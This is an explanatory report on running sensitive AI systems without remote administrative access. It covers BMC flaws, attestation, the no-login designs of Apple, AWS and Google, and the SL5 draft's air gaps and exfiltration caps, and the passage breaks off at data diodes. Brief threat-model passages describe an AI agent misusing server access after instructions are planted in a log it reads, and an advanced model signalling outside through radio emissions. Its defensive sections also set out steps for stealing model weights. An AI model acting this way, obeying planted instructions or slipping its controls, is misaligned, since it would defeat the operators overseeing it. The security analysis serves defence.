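# Hosting sensitive AI systems without remote administrative access

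## What remote administrative access is, and what it means to remove it

Remote administrative access is any way of inspecting or changing a running server over a network, using more rights than an ordinary user has. The engineers who run servers rarely work in the building that houses them, so they depend on this access to install software, read error logs, restart hung programs and diagnose hardware failures. Most commercial servers have several routes for this access.

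Remote administrative access to a server that runs an AI model can expose the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them has a working copy of the model. It can also expose the prompts and documents that users send, which are in readable form while the model works on them. Anyone who can change the server's software can alter the model's behaviour or add a program that copies everything out. For these reasons, some operators (the organisations that run the servers, and their staff) have built services that nobody can log in to remotely, and some security specialists want to cut the servers off from outside management altogether. Others object that engineers need access to repair a service when it fails.

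### The routes to one server

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides an AI data centre into four zones. The access zone connects to the outside world, checks the identity of users and administrators, and gives them interactive shells, which are text windows for typing commands. Administrators use the management zone to configure, update and monitor everything else. The computing zone contains the nodes, which are individual servers with their processors and AI accelerators, and the storage zone contains the training data and model files. Administrators usually log in to the access zone first and move from there to the management zone, according to earlier NIST guidance on supercomputers quoted by HPCwire (2023). The 2026 draft is voluntary for private companies, and its comment period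 closed on 25 September, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that the final version may be incorporated into procurement rules and contracts.

Suppose a node starts returning errors. This is routine, as hardware in large AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson. The engineer on call would traditionally start by logging in over SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol that gives her an encrypted text session on the node. If her account has root rights, meaning full control of the operating system, she can read any file, inspect any program's memory and replace any software. Such access puts the weights, the users' data and the integrity of the software at risk.

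Many operators have closed SSH and instead use a session agent, a small program on the node that connects outwards to a management service and opens a shell on request. The node no longer accepts incoming connections, and the service can record what the engineer types. She still gets a shell, and with root rights she can reach everything she could over SSH.

If a node's network fails, an administrator can use the serial console, a text connection that carries start-up messages and a login prompt. On many systems she can interrupt the start-up there and boot into a root shell without a password, which gives her control of the software and any unencrypted disk. These consoles are too easy to find. In *Lights Out*, Moore (2026) scanned the public internet for management equipment and got responses from 6,345 serial console servers.

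The failing program probably runs in a container, a package of software that an orchestrator such as Kubernetes places on whichever node has room. The orchestrator has a command that starts a program inside a running container, and the engineer can use it without an account on the node. If she uses this command on the container where the model is answering users, she can access both the weights and the prompts. Guo and Tomlinson list the orchestrator's interfaces among the routes an attacker could use to intercept training data or manipulate weights.

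A hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, may run beneath the operating system. Its administrator can pause a virtual machine, save all of its memory to a file and search the file later. Debug ports, which chip makers build in for testing, give similar access by letting an engineer halt a processor and read its registers and memory. Some boards connect these ports to the management hardware, so the engineer can use them remotely.

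If the administrator still has no answer, she asks the manufacturer. The manufacturer's support tools bundle logs and crash dumps for its engineers. A crash dump is a copy of memory, so it can include fragments of prompts or weights. Some support contracts also allow the manufacturer a live session, which gives a second company's staff access to the system.

Two other routes do not touch the faulty node directly. The first is the deployment pipeline, the chain of programs that builds new software and installs it across the fleet. Once the engineer has found the bug, she sends a correction through it. She cannot see weights or prompts through the pipeline, but she can change the software, and a release that contains a hidden copying program would expose both on every node that installs it. The second route is the key-management service, which stores the keys that decrypt the model files. Someone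 who can export a key, or change the rules on who receives one, can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights on their own machine.

### The computer beside the computer

When the node has frozen completely, she uses the remaining route, the baseboard management controller (BMC). This is a small separate computer on the server's board, with its own processor, memory and operating system. It starts before the server does and keeps running while the server is off. Moore notes that a single BMC login gives an administrator access to the keyboard and screen, the power switch, the firmware, the serial console and the disk image from which the server boots. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* shows that each DGX B300, a current AI server, has a dedicated BMC port, and that management traffic has a separate "out-of-band" network.

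In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, BMC software that AMI supplies to more than a dozen server manufacturers. An attacker who could reach the BMC over a network could bypass its password check and create an administrator account. MITRE's entry for the flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), rates its severity 10 out of 10 on the current scale. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-54085* (2025) lists a score of 9.8 on the older scale. The flaw remains severe even when the BMC can be reached only from an internal network, a case that Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* rates 9.4 on the current scale.

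Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published. On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2025), added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. Federal agencies had until 16 July to deal with it, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says it was the first BMC flaw on that list. CISA's alert names no victim and describes no attack, so the listing shows that someone used the flaw but not how widely.

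NVIDIA's researchers tested what an intruder can do after taking over a BMC, using other flaws in AMI's firmware, so this stage of an attack is better documented. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits. Starting with full control of the BMC, the researchers used its remote keyboard and screen to change the server's boot settings, then got a shell on the server's main operating system without entering any of that system's passwords. The disk was unencrypted. Secure Boot, which checks that start-up software carries an approved signature, was off, but the researchers confirmed that they could also disable it from the BMC. AMI has since patched the flaws.

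An intruder could get a root shell this way even if the operator had deleted SSH from every node in the fleet. Access can also be gained in the other direction, from the server to the BMC. Moore found that on controllers with the open-source OpenBMC firmware, root on the server is enough to create a BMC administrator without knowing any BMC password. The BMC keeps its accounts on its own storage, so an intruder who had root even briefly before the operator removed SSH could have left behind a login that survives a complete reinstallation of the server.

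A separate management network isn't enough to rule out remote access either, because many boards let the BMC share the server's ordinary network port. On several makes, an administrator can switch between the dedicated and shared ports with one command. Moore's scan found 83,659 BMCs responding on the public internet, after he excluded apparent decoys.

### Who would use the access

The most common worry is that an attacker will steal a credential, either by tricking an engineer into revealing a password or by copying a login token from her laptop. The attacker then has the same access to the node as the engineer. Flaws like the one in MegaRAC let an attacker in without a stolen credential.

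Stronger passwords don't protect against insiders, who already have valid credentials. Guo and Tomlinson list employees, contractors and administrators among those who could steal, sabotage or accidentally expose models and training data, and note that the data can be taken out very quickly.

An employee who means no harm can still be forced to misuse her remote access. A government may order her to copy a customer's data, perhaps in secret, or a criminal may threaten her family. If no login exists, she can truthfully say that she has nothing to hand over, although the same pressure could then be put on the people who write the next software release.

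The list should also include AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. Guo and Tomlinson class them as insiders because they act autonomously. An agent that diagnoses faulty nodes needs the same access as the engineer whose work it takes over. It may misuse that access because someone has planted instructions in a log file it reads, or because its own aims are harmful. The model that drives the agent may also be the one whose weights the node is supposed to protect.

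### Three degrees of removal

"Nobody can log in" can mean quite different things, and the weakest version leaves a good deal open.

The mildest degree of removal is to have no interactive login. No person can open a shell on a node by any route, and engineers manage the fleet through a fixed set of commands. Those commands may still be powerful. For example, if a command saves a program's memory to a file for later study, that file can carry users' prompts out of the system.

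A stricter degree of removal allows no administrative command that exposes weights, prompts, memory or keys. Engineers can still restart a node, take it out of service, read its temperature and error counts, or install an approved release.

The strictest degree of removal eliminates the administrative network path itself. Users can still send requests and receive answers, but the servers have no management connection to any outside network, so anyone who wants to change them has to enter a secured site.

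| Route | No interactive login | No command that exposes content | No administrative network path |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH, session agents | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Serial console | No login; start-up messages remain | Filtered messages only | Inside the site only |
| Orchestrator's command function | No shell; preset commands remain | Restart and scheduling only | Inside the site only |
| Hypervisor | Memory snapshots may remain | Start, stop and placement only | Inside the site only |
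| BMC | No remote screen or console; power, firmware and boot control remain | Power, health readings and approved firmware | No connection to outside networks |
| Debug ports | May remain | Disabled | Disabled, or inside the site only |
| Vendor support tools | Crash dumps may remain | Error counts without memory contents | Staff carry approved files out |
| Deployment pipeline | Remains | Remains, for approved releases | Staff carry releases in |
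| Key-management service | Remains | No key export; release rules remain | Inside the site only |

Each degree has a much weaker counterpart that leaves the access in place. A company can forbid its staff to log in to production servers but leave the SSH program running. It can forbid them to save users' memory but leave the command for doing so installed, or block the management network with a firewall rule that an administrator can reverse. These measures depend on employees choosing not to use the access, so they do not stop a thief or an employee under orders. A practical test is whether an attacker with every credential in the company could get in without first installing different software or visiting the building. Logging does not change the result. HPCwire reports that MIT replaced its administrators' direct root login with sudo, a command that grants root rights and logs each use,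 which made misuse easier to trace but did not reduce the administrators' powers.

The table also shows that the stricter of the two networked degrees keeps the deployment pipeline, so the next release could put a shell back. An outsider who wants to rely on the removal therefore needs a way to learn which software a node has loaded without asking the operator.

### How a client can refuse an altered node

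The main component is a trusted execution environment (TEE), which processor makers supply. A TEE is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates and whose memory it encrypts, so that the host's operating system, its hypervisor and their administrators cannot read it. When software starts inside a TEE, the hardware computes a measurement of it. This is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if even one character of the software does. In remote attestation, the processor signs a statement of that measurement with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and another computer checks the statement before trusting the node. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the three checks: the signature must be genuine, the measurement must match one that the checker already trusts, and the statement must contain a random number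 that the checker has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old statement.

Suppose an attacker has taken over a node through its BMC. He cannot read the TEE's memory, so he shuts the service down and restarts it from a modified copy of the software with a remote shell added. A hospital's computer then connects to send a patient's notes, but first it sends a fresh random number and requests an attestation. The reply contains that number and has a valid signature, because the processor is genuine. However, the measurement in the reply begins with 91d4, and the only release on the hospital's approved list begins with 3fa8, so the hospital's computer closes the connection without sending the notes. The key-management service can apply the same test before it gives a node the key to the model, which is known as key release. In that case, the altered node never obtains readable weights either.

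Any system built on this protection inherits its limits. The measurement covers the software only as it started, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in an approved program. A match shows only that the node loaded the approved release, and the check still succeeds if that release contains a shell or writes users' prompts to a log. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists three other threats that remain: a corrupt administrator of the key-release service, physical attacks on the hardware, and side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. A TEE also does not protect availability, because the operator can still switch the machine off.

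People who accept most of this still disagree about how much access to remove. Some would remove every remote login and manage servers through a fixed set of commands, as Apple and AWS do in some of their services. Others would also disconnect the servers from outside management, as in SL5, a draft standard for AI models that the most capable states would try to steal. Still others would keep emergency access that is normally closed, gives engineers wide powers during an incident and records what they do.

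## The case for removing every remote login

Apple made the argument for removing remote logins in 2024, when it introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the service that handles Apple Intelligence requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Unlike a messaging service, which can carry encrypted messages without reading them, a large model can't work on an encrypted prompt. The prompt has to be readable on the server, so an administrator with full rights there can usually read it too.

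According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, remote administrative access is hardest to control during an outage, when administrators log in with very wide powers over SSH or a similar shell. A company may have good rules about who can open such a session, but limits on what that person does once inside are extremely difficult to enforce. An administrator who copies data off a failing server to save it may copy users' prompts by accident. Ransomware gangs also target administrators' credentials because those credentials open these sessions.

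Google is mainly concerned with insiders. Its technical brief, *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), considers an employee who changes the software to copy data out, one who uses a person's network address to pick out that person's requests, and several employees acting together. The last case matters because many companies require two people to approve sensitive access, which stops one dishonest engineer but not two who collude. The two-person rule doesn't help against a court order either.

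Removing every remote login also lets customers verify that the software has no login program. Suppose a company allows emergency logins, but requires two managers to approve each session, ends it after an hour, and records every keystroke. A hospital that sends patients' notes to the service can't observe any of this. It can read the policy, or an auditor's report on some earlier period, but it can't find out whether someone logged in this morning. Attestation doesn't help, because the measurement stays the same when somebody uses a login that the approved software contains. If the software contains no login program, a specialist can confirm that by inspecting it, and attestation can then show the hospital that the node is running the inspected software.

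### A stolen support key

The December 2024 breach of the US Treasury is a well-documented example of an attack through remote support. The Treasury's help desk used a cloud service from the software company BeyondTrust to support staff remotely, and someone obtained a key that BeyondTrust used to secure the service.

In a letter to the Senate Banking Committee on 30 December, the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2024) said that the intruder used the key to override the service's security. The intruder then reached the workstations of some staff in the Treasury's Departmental Offices and the unclassified documents on them. The Treasury attributed the attack to a state-sponsored group from China, and said that BeyondTrust's service was offline by then and that it had no evidence of continuing access.

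According to the security company Wiz, BeyondTrust first noticed unusual activity on 2 December and discovered that the key had been stolen on 5 December. BeyondTrust told the Treasury on 8 December. TechTarget reported that it was unclear how the attackers had got the key, and that BeyondTrust said a limited number of customers were affected.

The Treasury did not hold the key, so it could not have guarded it better. An AI company that lets a hardware manufacturer open live support sessions on its nodes likewise depends on the manufacturer's security to keep intruders out. The breach is weaker evidence for removing remote access rather than controlling it more tightly. The intruder reached office computers, where a help desk has good reason to see the screen, and requiring the Treasury's approval for each session might also have stopped the attack.

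### Four systems without a login

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out virtual machines through its EC2 service. They run on hardware and a hypervisor that together make up the Nitro System. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or read customer data on its encrypted disks. Employees doing maintenance, even those with the highest rights, have to use a limited set of administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The system checks the employee's identity and permissions before it runs a command, and it logs each one. AWS admits that this makes a few faults harder to investigate, but considers the tradeoff worthwhile.

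Nitro keeps out only AWS's staff. A company that rents EC2 machines to run a model decides whether its engineers can log in to them. If they can, a thief with one engineer's credentials can reach the weights and prompts without attacking Nitro.

Mantle, the engine that runs models for Bedrock, applies the same approach to the model service itself. AWS's customers use Bedrock to access models from several developers. AWS's general rule is to give employees only the access a task requires, only for as long as they need it, and to log and audit what they do. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a stricter arrangement, in which no AWS employee can sign in to the underlying machines. AWS has left out SSH, serial consoles and Session Manager, its own version of the session agents described earlier. The service accepts only software updates with a valid signature.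 The parts of Mantle that handle weights and prompts also produce signed measurements through NitroTPM, a security module for EC2 machines.

Developers whose models run on Bedrock have no access to customers' data either, because the models run in an account Bedrock owns. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that both of the service's network addresses for model requests now lead to Mantle, so the design covers every model on Bedrock. LiteLLM's *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, a guide for software developers, lists Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview among them. If AWS's description is accurate, a large commercial service can run from day to day without shells on its nodes.

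Apple's PCC nodes run a cut-down operating system, derived from iOS and macOS, with no remote shell or interactive debugger. Engineers can't switch on Developer Mode, the setting that allows debugging on Apple's other devices, and the system doesn't include the tools they would need for debugging. Staff receive a small set of operational metrics, and the only log entries that can leave a node are of types Apple has specified and reviewed in advance.

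Leaving out the shell would achieve little if an engineer could add one to a running node. Apple therefore gives each node a list of permitted programs, signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, loads the list at start-up, and nobody can change it afterwards. The node also prevents programs from generating new executable code while they run, which blocks a common way to bypass such lists.

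Some settings on a PCC node can still change between restarts. The contents list of Apple's PCC Security Guide, in a copy on the website ConductAtlas, has an entry for runtime-configurable properties that manage how a node behaves. A setting can be harmless, such as the number of requests a node accepts at once, but one that switched on fuller logging, for example, could restore some of what Apple removed. Anyone reviewing a no-login design therefore has to examine its settings as well as its programs.

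Apple also plans for an attacker breaking into a node anyway, perhaps by attacking the hardware. A user's device encrypts each request so that only a small group of nodes can read it. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address, and the request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user. An attacker who controls one node would therefore see only a small share of all requests and couldn't choose whose requests they were.

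Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) describes two initial uses on Pixel phones: suggestions from the Magic Cue assistant and summaries of voice recordings. Requests arrive at front-end servers inside TEEs on AMD processors, then pass to Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, which run the Gemini models. The TPU machines don't have a standard TEE. Google calls them a "hardened TPU platform" and says their privacy and security are comparable to a typical TEE's.

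Google says that no one can open a shell or run arbitrary programs on these nodes, and that staff cannot access user data even in "break glass" emergencies. Google also restricts what data can leave the system in monitoring output, logs and crash dumps, and by default none does. Machines within the system check each other's attestation before they exchange data. The user's phone checks only the front-end server. An internal Google service checks the machines behind it against Google's own list of approved measurements, so the user relies on Google for that check.

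According to Google's brief, the system discards user data when the session ends. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google plans to add server-side memory that carries over between a user's devices, which may complicate this. Data kept after a session needs storage and a key that also persist. A no-login design then has to prevent staff from obtaining that key for as long as the memory exists.

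These descriptions come from the companies that built the systems. None of the designs removes ordinary software flaws. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple Private*, reports on a researcher who used a flaw in PCC's start-up checks to write files with the highest system privileges.

### Draining and restarting a faulty node

Suppose a node in a system like PCC starts returning errors at three in the morning. The commands and figures in this example are invented, but the limits on what an engineer can do follow from what Apple and NVIDIA have published.

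The engineer on call sees that the node's error count has risen from two an hour to 400, and that one accelerator is reporting memory faults. She can't log in to look for the request that set off the errors, as she would on a traditional server, so she has only these readings to work from. NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* says that operators need signals about health, capacity, failures and attestation, but not prompts, responses, weights or keys.

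She first drains the node, which means she stops new work from reaching it. She does this by sending a command to the load balancer, the program that distributes requests among the nodes. PCC's load balancer doesn't have the keys to users' requests, so changing its settings doesn't give her access to them. A phone encrypts its request for a group of nodes, so another node in the group can still read and answer it.

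The number of requests in progress on the faulty node falls from nine to one and stays there. The engineer can wait longer or cut off the last request, which would make the user resend it. She can't open the request to see why it has hung or save the program's memory for a colleague to study.

She then sends the restart command. If the operating system no longer responds, she can switch the power off and on through the BMC, from which the operator has removed the remote screen and keyboard. A PCC node encrypts its data volume with a random key that the Secure Enclave replaces at every restart and never stores. Anything the node wrote there before the restart is therefore unreadable, including any trace of the hung request. This protects the user's privacy, but the engineer may have lost evidence about the fault.

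At startup, the node loads only software that Apple has signed and produces a new attestation. Users' devices check the attestation and the node's certificate before encrypting anything for it. In a system that uses key release, the node must also pass a check before it receives the key to the model. The engineer has no command that skips these checks, even if the service is short of capacity. If the memory faults return, she takes the node out of service and asks someone in the building to replace the accelerator. If 50 other nodes develop the same errors, the cause is more likely to be a software bug, which she can't fix by restarting machines.

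A thief with her credentials could run the same commands. He couldn't retrieve a prompt with them, but he could drain and restart healthy nodes until the service failed. If he had already broken into one node by other means, he might also drain many of the others so that a larger share of requests reached the one he controlled. Apple has considered an attacker who controls both a node and the load balancer, and it made the load balancer's choices open to statistical auditing so that an unusual pattern should be noticeable. The commands that remain in a no-login design therefore need protection too, although stealing access to them does much less damage than stealing a root shell.

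### Apple's system on Google's machines

Until 2026 PCC ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. On 8 June 2026 Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). The new machines handle the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software. Apple now has to keep out another company's administrators, in buildings it doesn't run.

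Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* keeps the original requirements, including the ban on privileged access to running nodes, but meets them with other companies' hardware. The main processors are Intel's, with a feature called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) explains that TDX turns a whole virtual machine into a TEE, so even a Google administrator with full control of the host cannot access its memory.

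A large model does most of its calculations on GPUs, which TDX alone doesn't cover. According to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, PCC uses NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs with confidential computing switched on to extend the protection along the whole path from processor to GPU.

The third component is Google's Titan chip, which protects the machine while it starts up. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Titan as sitting directly after the flash memory that holds the machine's start-up code, so that it can guard what the other components load from there. Titan is a root of trust, the hardware that later security checks depend on.

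In ordinary confidential computing, the host's administrators can keep their logins because the trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to make those logins harmless. Apple says it doesn't rely on this alone, and gives side channels as one reason. For example, an administrator with root on the host is well placed to measure small timing differences and infer something about the data inside the TEE. Apple therefore applies its ban on privileged access to everything on the machine, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application. Google and Apple built an open-source version of the host software for this purpose, and outsiders can inspect it.

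Apple also keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. It is append-only, so nobody can delete or alter an entry without leaving evidence. A well-funded attacker could buy a server with the same Intel and NVIDIA parts, take it apart in a laboratory and extract its signing keys. He could then produce validly signed attestations for software that copies out every prompt. Because his server isn't in the ledger, Apple has grounds to reject it despite the valid signatures. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple tracks the physical components itself rather than relying on Google's attestation. However, the ledger is less useful if somebody tampers with a machine after Apple has recorded it.

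For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires software attestation to use at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. An attacker who could forge Intel's signatures would still need a second vendor's hardware to confirm the same false measurement. Both vendors are much less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone, unless they share a design flaw or a supplier.

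Apple has divided the software so that a break-in at one point exposes less. A separate process first reads the data from the network, since that is where a malicious request would do its damage. The shared software that runs the model restarts often, so an intruder would soon lose access. The keys that decrypt requests are in another confidential virtual machine, which takes no outside input.

An iPhone will send data only to PCC software that Apple has cryptographically signed, so Google can't substitute its own version and receive users' requests. Someone could still gain access through Apple's release process, whether the software runs on Google's machines or Apple's.

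Not all of these protections were working when the service began. Apple's announcement said that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the complete set during the summer preview. It didn't list the missing ones, so users who joined the preview couldn't tell how far their requests depended on trust in Google's staff. Apple promised to update the PCC Security Guide later in 2026. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* explains that the guide covers how PCC's protections hold up in various attack scenarios. Apple's own chips and Google's machines fail in different ways, so the earlier analysis can't simply carry over. The update would need to say which vendors provide the two roots of trust for each component and when each protection came into force.

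### User data and model weights

The four designs differ in what they protect. All of them keep the operator's staff away from user data, but the companies say much less about model weights.

| System | Whose access it removes | User data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | AWS staff | Protected from AWS if a customer keeps it on EC2 | Protected from AWS if a customer keeps them on EC2 |
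| AWS Mantle | AWS staff, customers' staff and model developers | Prompts and answers protected | No login to the nodes; attestation of the services that handle weights |
| Apple PCC | Apple staff, and Google staff on Google Cloud | Protected, and deleted after the response | Protected against alteration; the stated privacy guarantees cover user data |
| Google Private AI Compute | Google staff | Protected, and discarded after the session | No shell on the nodes; the stated privacy guarantees cover user data |

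Apple and Google designed their systems for people worried about the privacy of their messages and recordings. According to Apple's description of PCC, model files have the same protection against tampering as the operating system. This stops an intruder from swapping in a different model but doesn't keep the weights secret. The lack of a shell does make weights harder to steal from a node, though neither company has promised its users this protection.

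Several of PCC's defences also work better for prompts than they would for weights. A prompt is on a node only briefly, and a restart destroys whatever the node wrote to disk, but the weights have to be loaded again after every restart. An attacker who breaks into one PCC node sees only a small share of users' requests, whereas each node that serves a model needs all of the model's weights, or a large part of them if the model is split across several machines. One break-in could be enough to steal the model, so an operator mainly worried about weight theft benefits less from Apple's method of spreading requests across nodes.

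Weights also exist in places that these designs don't cover. The developer trained the model on other machines, stores copies of it, and usually has researchers who work on it directly. When an outside developer supplies a model to Bedrock, Mantle can protect the copy that AWS runs but not the one that the developer keeps. A sensible thief would try the least protected copy. Removing logins from the machines that serve users therefore does a lot for those users' privacy, but it covers only some of the machines that hold the weights.

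NVIDIA's guidance treats both as secret from the company that runs the hardware. The model's developer decides which events the software reports and is responsible for keeping confidential material out of the reports, while the hardware's operator decides whether to collect them. This suits a developer that rents servers from a company it doesn't fully trust, but it doesn't restrict the developer's own engineers, who could write a release that reports too much.

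Operators can still switch off any of these services. AWS can shut down a host, Apple can take its nodes out of use, and Google can cut the power to the machines it runs for Apple. Operators need this ability so they can quickly isolate a faulty or compromised node. The same ability means a government, or an intruder with the right commands, can interrupt the service without being able to read anything in it.

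## The case for disconnecting the servers as well

The services that Apple, AWS and Google run without logins still accept commands and software releases over a network. Some program has to receive those messages, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to take over the machine without a password, as was possible with the flaw in MegaRAC. A criminal gang may never find such a flaw, but a large intelligence service can put hundreds of people on the search, buy the same hardware to practise on, and keep what it finds secret for years. People who worry mainly about the most capable states therefore want to remove the network connection too.

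RAND, a US research institute, named this level of defence Security Level 5 (SL5) in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. A system at SL5 could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public. They have years to work, up to $1 billion to spend, and access that their government has built up over decades. Most companies plan for much less capable attackers. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls that a company could introduce within six to 12 months to defend against organised criminals and insiders.

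### The SL5 draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, released version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026. Its leaders are Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a conference talk, that the aim was to let US AI companies choose SL5 within three years. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so that a company could later switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, although the draft's acknowledgements say this doesn't imply endorsement.

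The main intended user is an AI company close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. This explains why the SL5 Network has an air gap, which would make no sense for Apple or AWS. The network has no connection to any external network, and no part of it is open to the public.

The network can still join data centres and offices in different cities over encrypted links. At each site, the traffic must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, for the same reason that Apple requires two independent roots of trust.

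This network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights of the models that need SL5 protection and every system that has to read those weights to train the models, answer requests or study the models' internal workings. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and no network may connect one enclave directly to another.

Only tested and signed code can run in an enclave. AI researchers normally type a few lines of code, look at the result and try again, but the draft bans interactive coding environments in enclaves. Researchers have to write their programs outside, wait for the company to test and sign them, and then send them in. They can experiment more freely in the rest of the SL5 Network. Programs written by a model may also run there, in confined environments away from the weights.

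The draft also limits what an intruder gains by taking over a node's main operating system. The AI accelerators must encrypt data before it leaves the chip and block the rest of the machine from accessing their memory, even for someone with root rights. They also check the signature on every program they run, including the small routines that carry out individual calculations.

Signatures alone aren't enough, because an intruder could copy out the weights by calling approved routines in a particular order. The operator has to make the chip accept only approved sequences, or combine the routines into larger ones and verify that these can't leak data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that commercial chips don't yet meet all the requirements they set. For instance, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on a trusted execution environment in the main processor, and the makers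 of commercial chips don't claim to stop physical attacks.

All this equipment sits in "Red Zones", rooms built largely to the US government's rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and visiting technicians must be escorted constantly. Phones, cameras and microphones are banned. Racks in the enclaves need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, because electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a spy with the right receiver can interpret. An advanced model might even vary those signals deliberately to communicate with someone outside.

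### Administration from another secured site

Because the SL5 Network can span several cities, an engineer may be hundreds of miles from the servers she looks after. The draft neither describes nor forbids remote administration from another secured site. It lets code deployments and requests from other programs cross an enclave's boundary, so some remote management is possible.

Suppose the engineer works in a Red Zone in San Francisco and the enclave is in Texas. She can send it a signed release, and she can probably use a restart command if the operator has provided one. A general-purpose shell would be hard to reconcile with the draft, since it would let her run commands that nobody had tested or signed. Administration within the SL5 Network could therefore look much like AWS's, with a fixed set of commands and no login.

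The main difference is that she has to work from inside a Red Zone. A thief who copies her credentials can't use them from a laptop in another country, because no outside network leads to the enclave. He would have to enter a Red Zone, recruit someone who works there, or break into the encrypted link between the two sites. The draft leaves open whether long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row.

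An operator who wants to rule out remote administration would therefore need to add a rule that staff can change an enclave only from inside its building. The operator would also have to check how the enclave's boundary handles traffic to the BMCs. If the boundary lets through the BMCs' remote screen and keyboard, staff elsewhere on the SL5 Network could use them to get around the ban on interactive work.

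### A cap on what can leave

The most unusual control in the draft is a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. Hardware enforces it, so an intruder can't raise it by changing a setting. The limit also works when nobody notices the theft, because it applies equally to all outgoing data. Most tools against data theft look for suspicious traffic, and a skilled attacker can evade them by disguising stolen weights as ordinary output.

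Thiergart and colleagues leave each operator to choose the limit. As an illustration, take one megabit per second, which is far slower than a home broadband connection, and a model whose weights fill two terabytes:

- 2 terabytes × 8 = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The thief would need the whole connection for those 185 days, so the enclave's legitimate output would stop and somebody would presumably investigate. If he used only a tenth of the connection to stay hidden, the theft would take about five years.

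The same limit applies to the operator. At one megabit per second, everything that leaves the enclave, including answers, logs and error reports, must fit within 10.8 gigabytes a day. That is plenty for text, since it would carry about 2.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words) at roughly four bytes each. But an engineer who wants to study a crash elsewhere would need more than 18 days to copy out the contents of a single accelerator with 200 gigabytes of memory. The paper suggests saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

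A thief could need far less than 185 days. He can store each of the model's numbers less precisely, which makes the copy much smaller but somewhat worse. Going from 16 bits per number to four cuts the time to 46 days. If the company keeps the same model in four enclaves and he has broken into all of them, he can take a quarter from each and finish in under 12 days. An operator should therefore base the cap on the smallest useful copy of the model and apply it to all the enclaves combined.

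The cap also does little to protect small amounts of data. A 50-kilobyte patient record could be sent out in 0.4 seconds, so the cap can't replace the protections that Apple built for users' prompts. An encryption key would take less than a thousandth of a second. The draft requires companies to move large files between enclaves on encrypted physical media, and someone who stole a drive containing the weights would need only the key to read them. The draft requires each accelerator in an enclave to hold its keys in a separate secure component, and the keys for the drives need similar protection.

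Research secrets are also small; a new training method may fit on a few pages. A rival who learns it could build a comparable model without stealing any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, finds that keeping such secrets from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, close vetting, and restrictions on staff travel, remote work and communication.

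### Data diodes and RAND's inference centre

Unlike a cap, which limits how fast data can travel, a data diode lets it travel in only one direction. A typical diode is an optical cable with a transmitter at one end, a receiver at the other and no return fibre. An intruder who takes control of a firewall can reconfigure it remotely, but he can't make a receiver send light. To send data the other way, he would have to go to the site and change the equipment.

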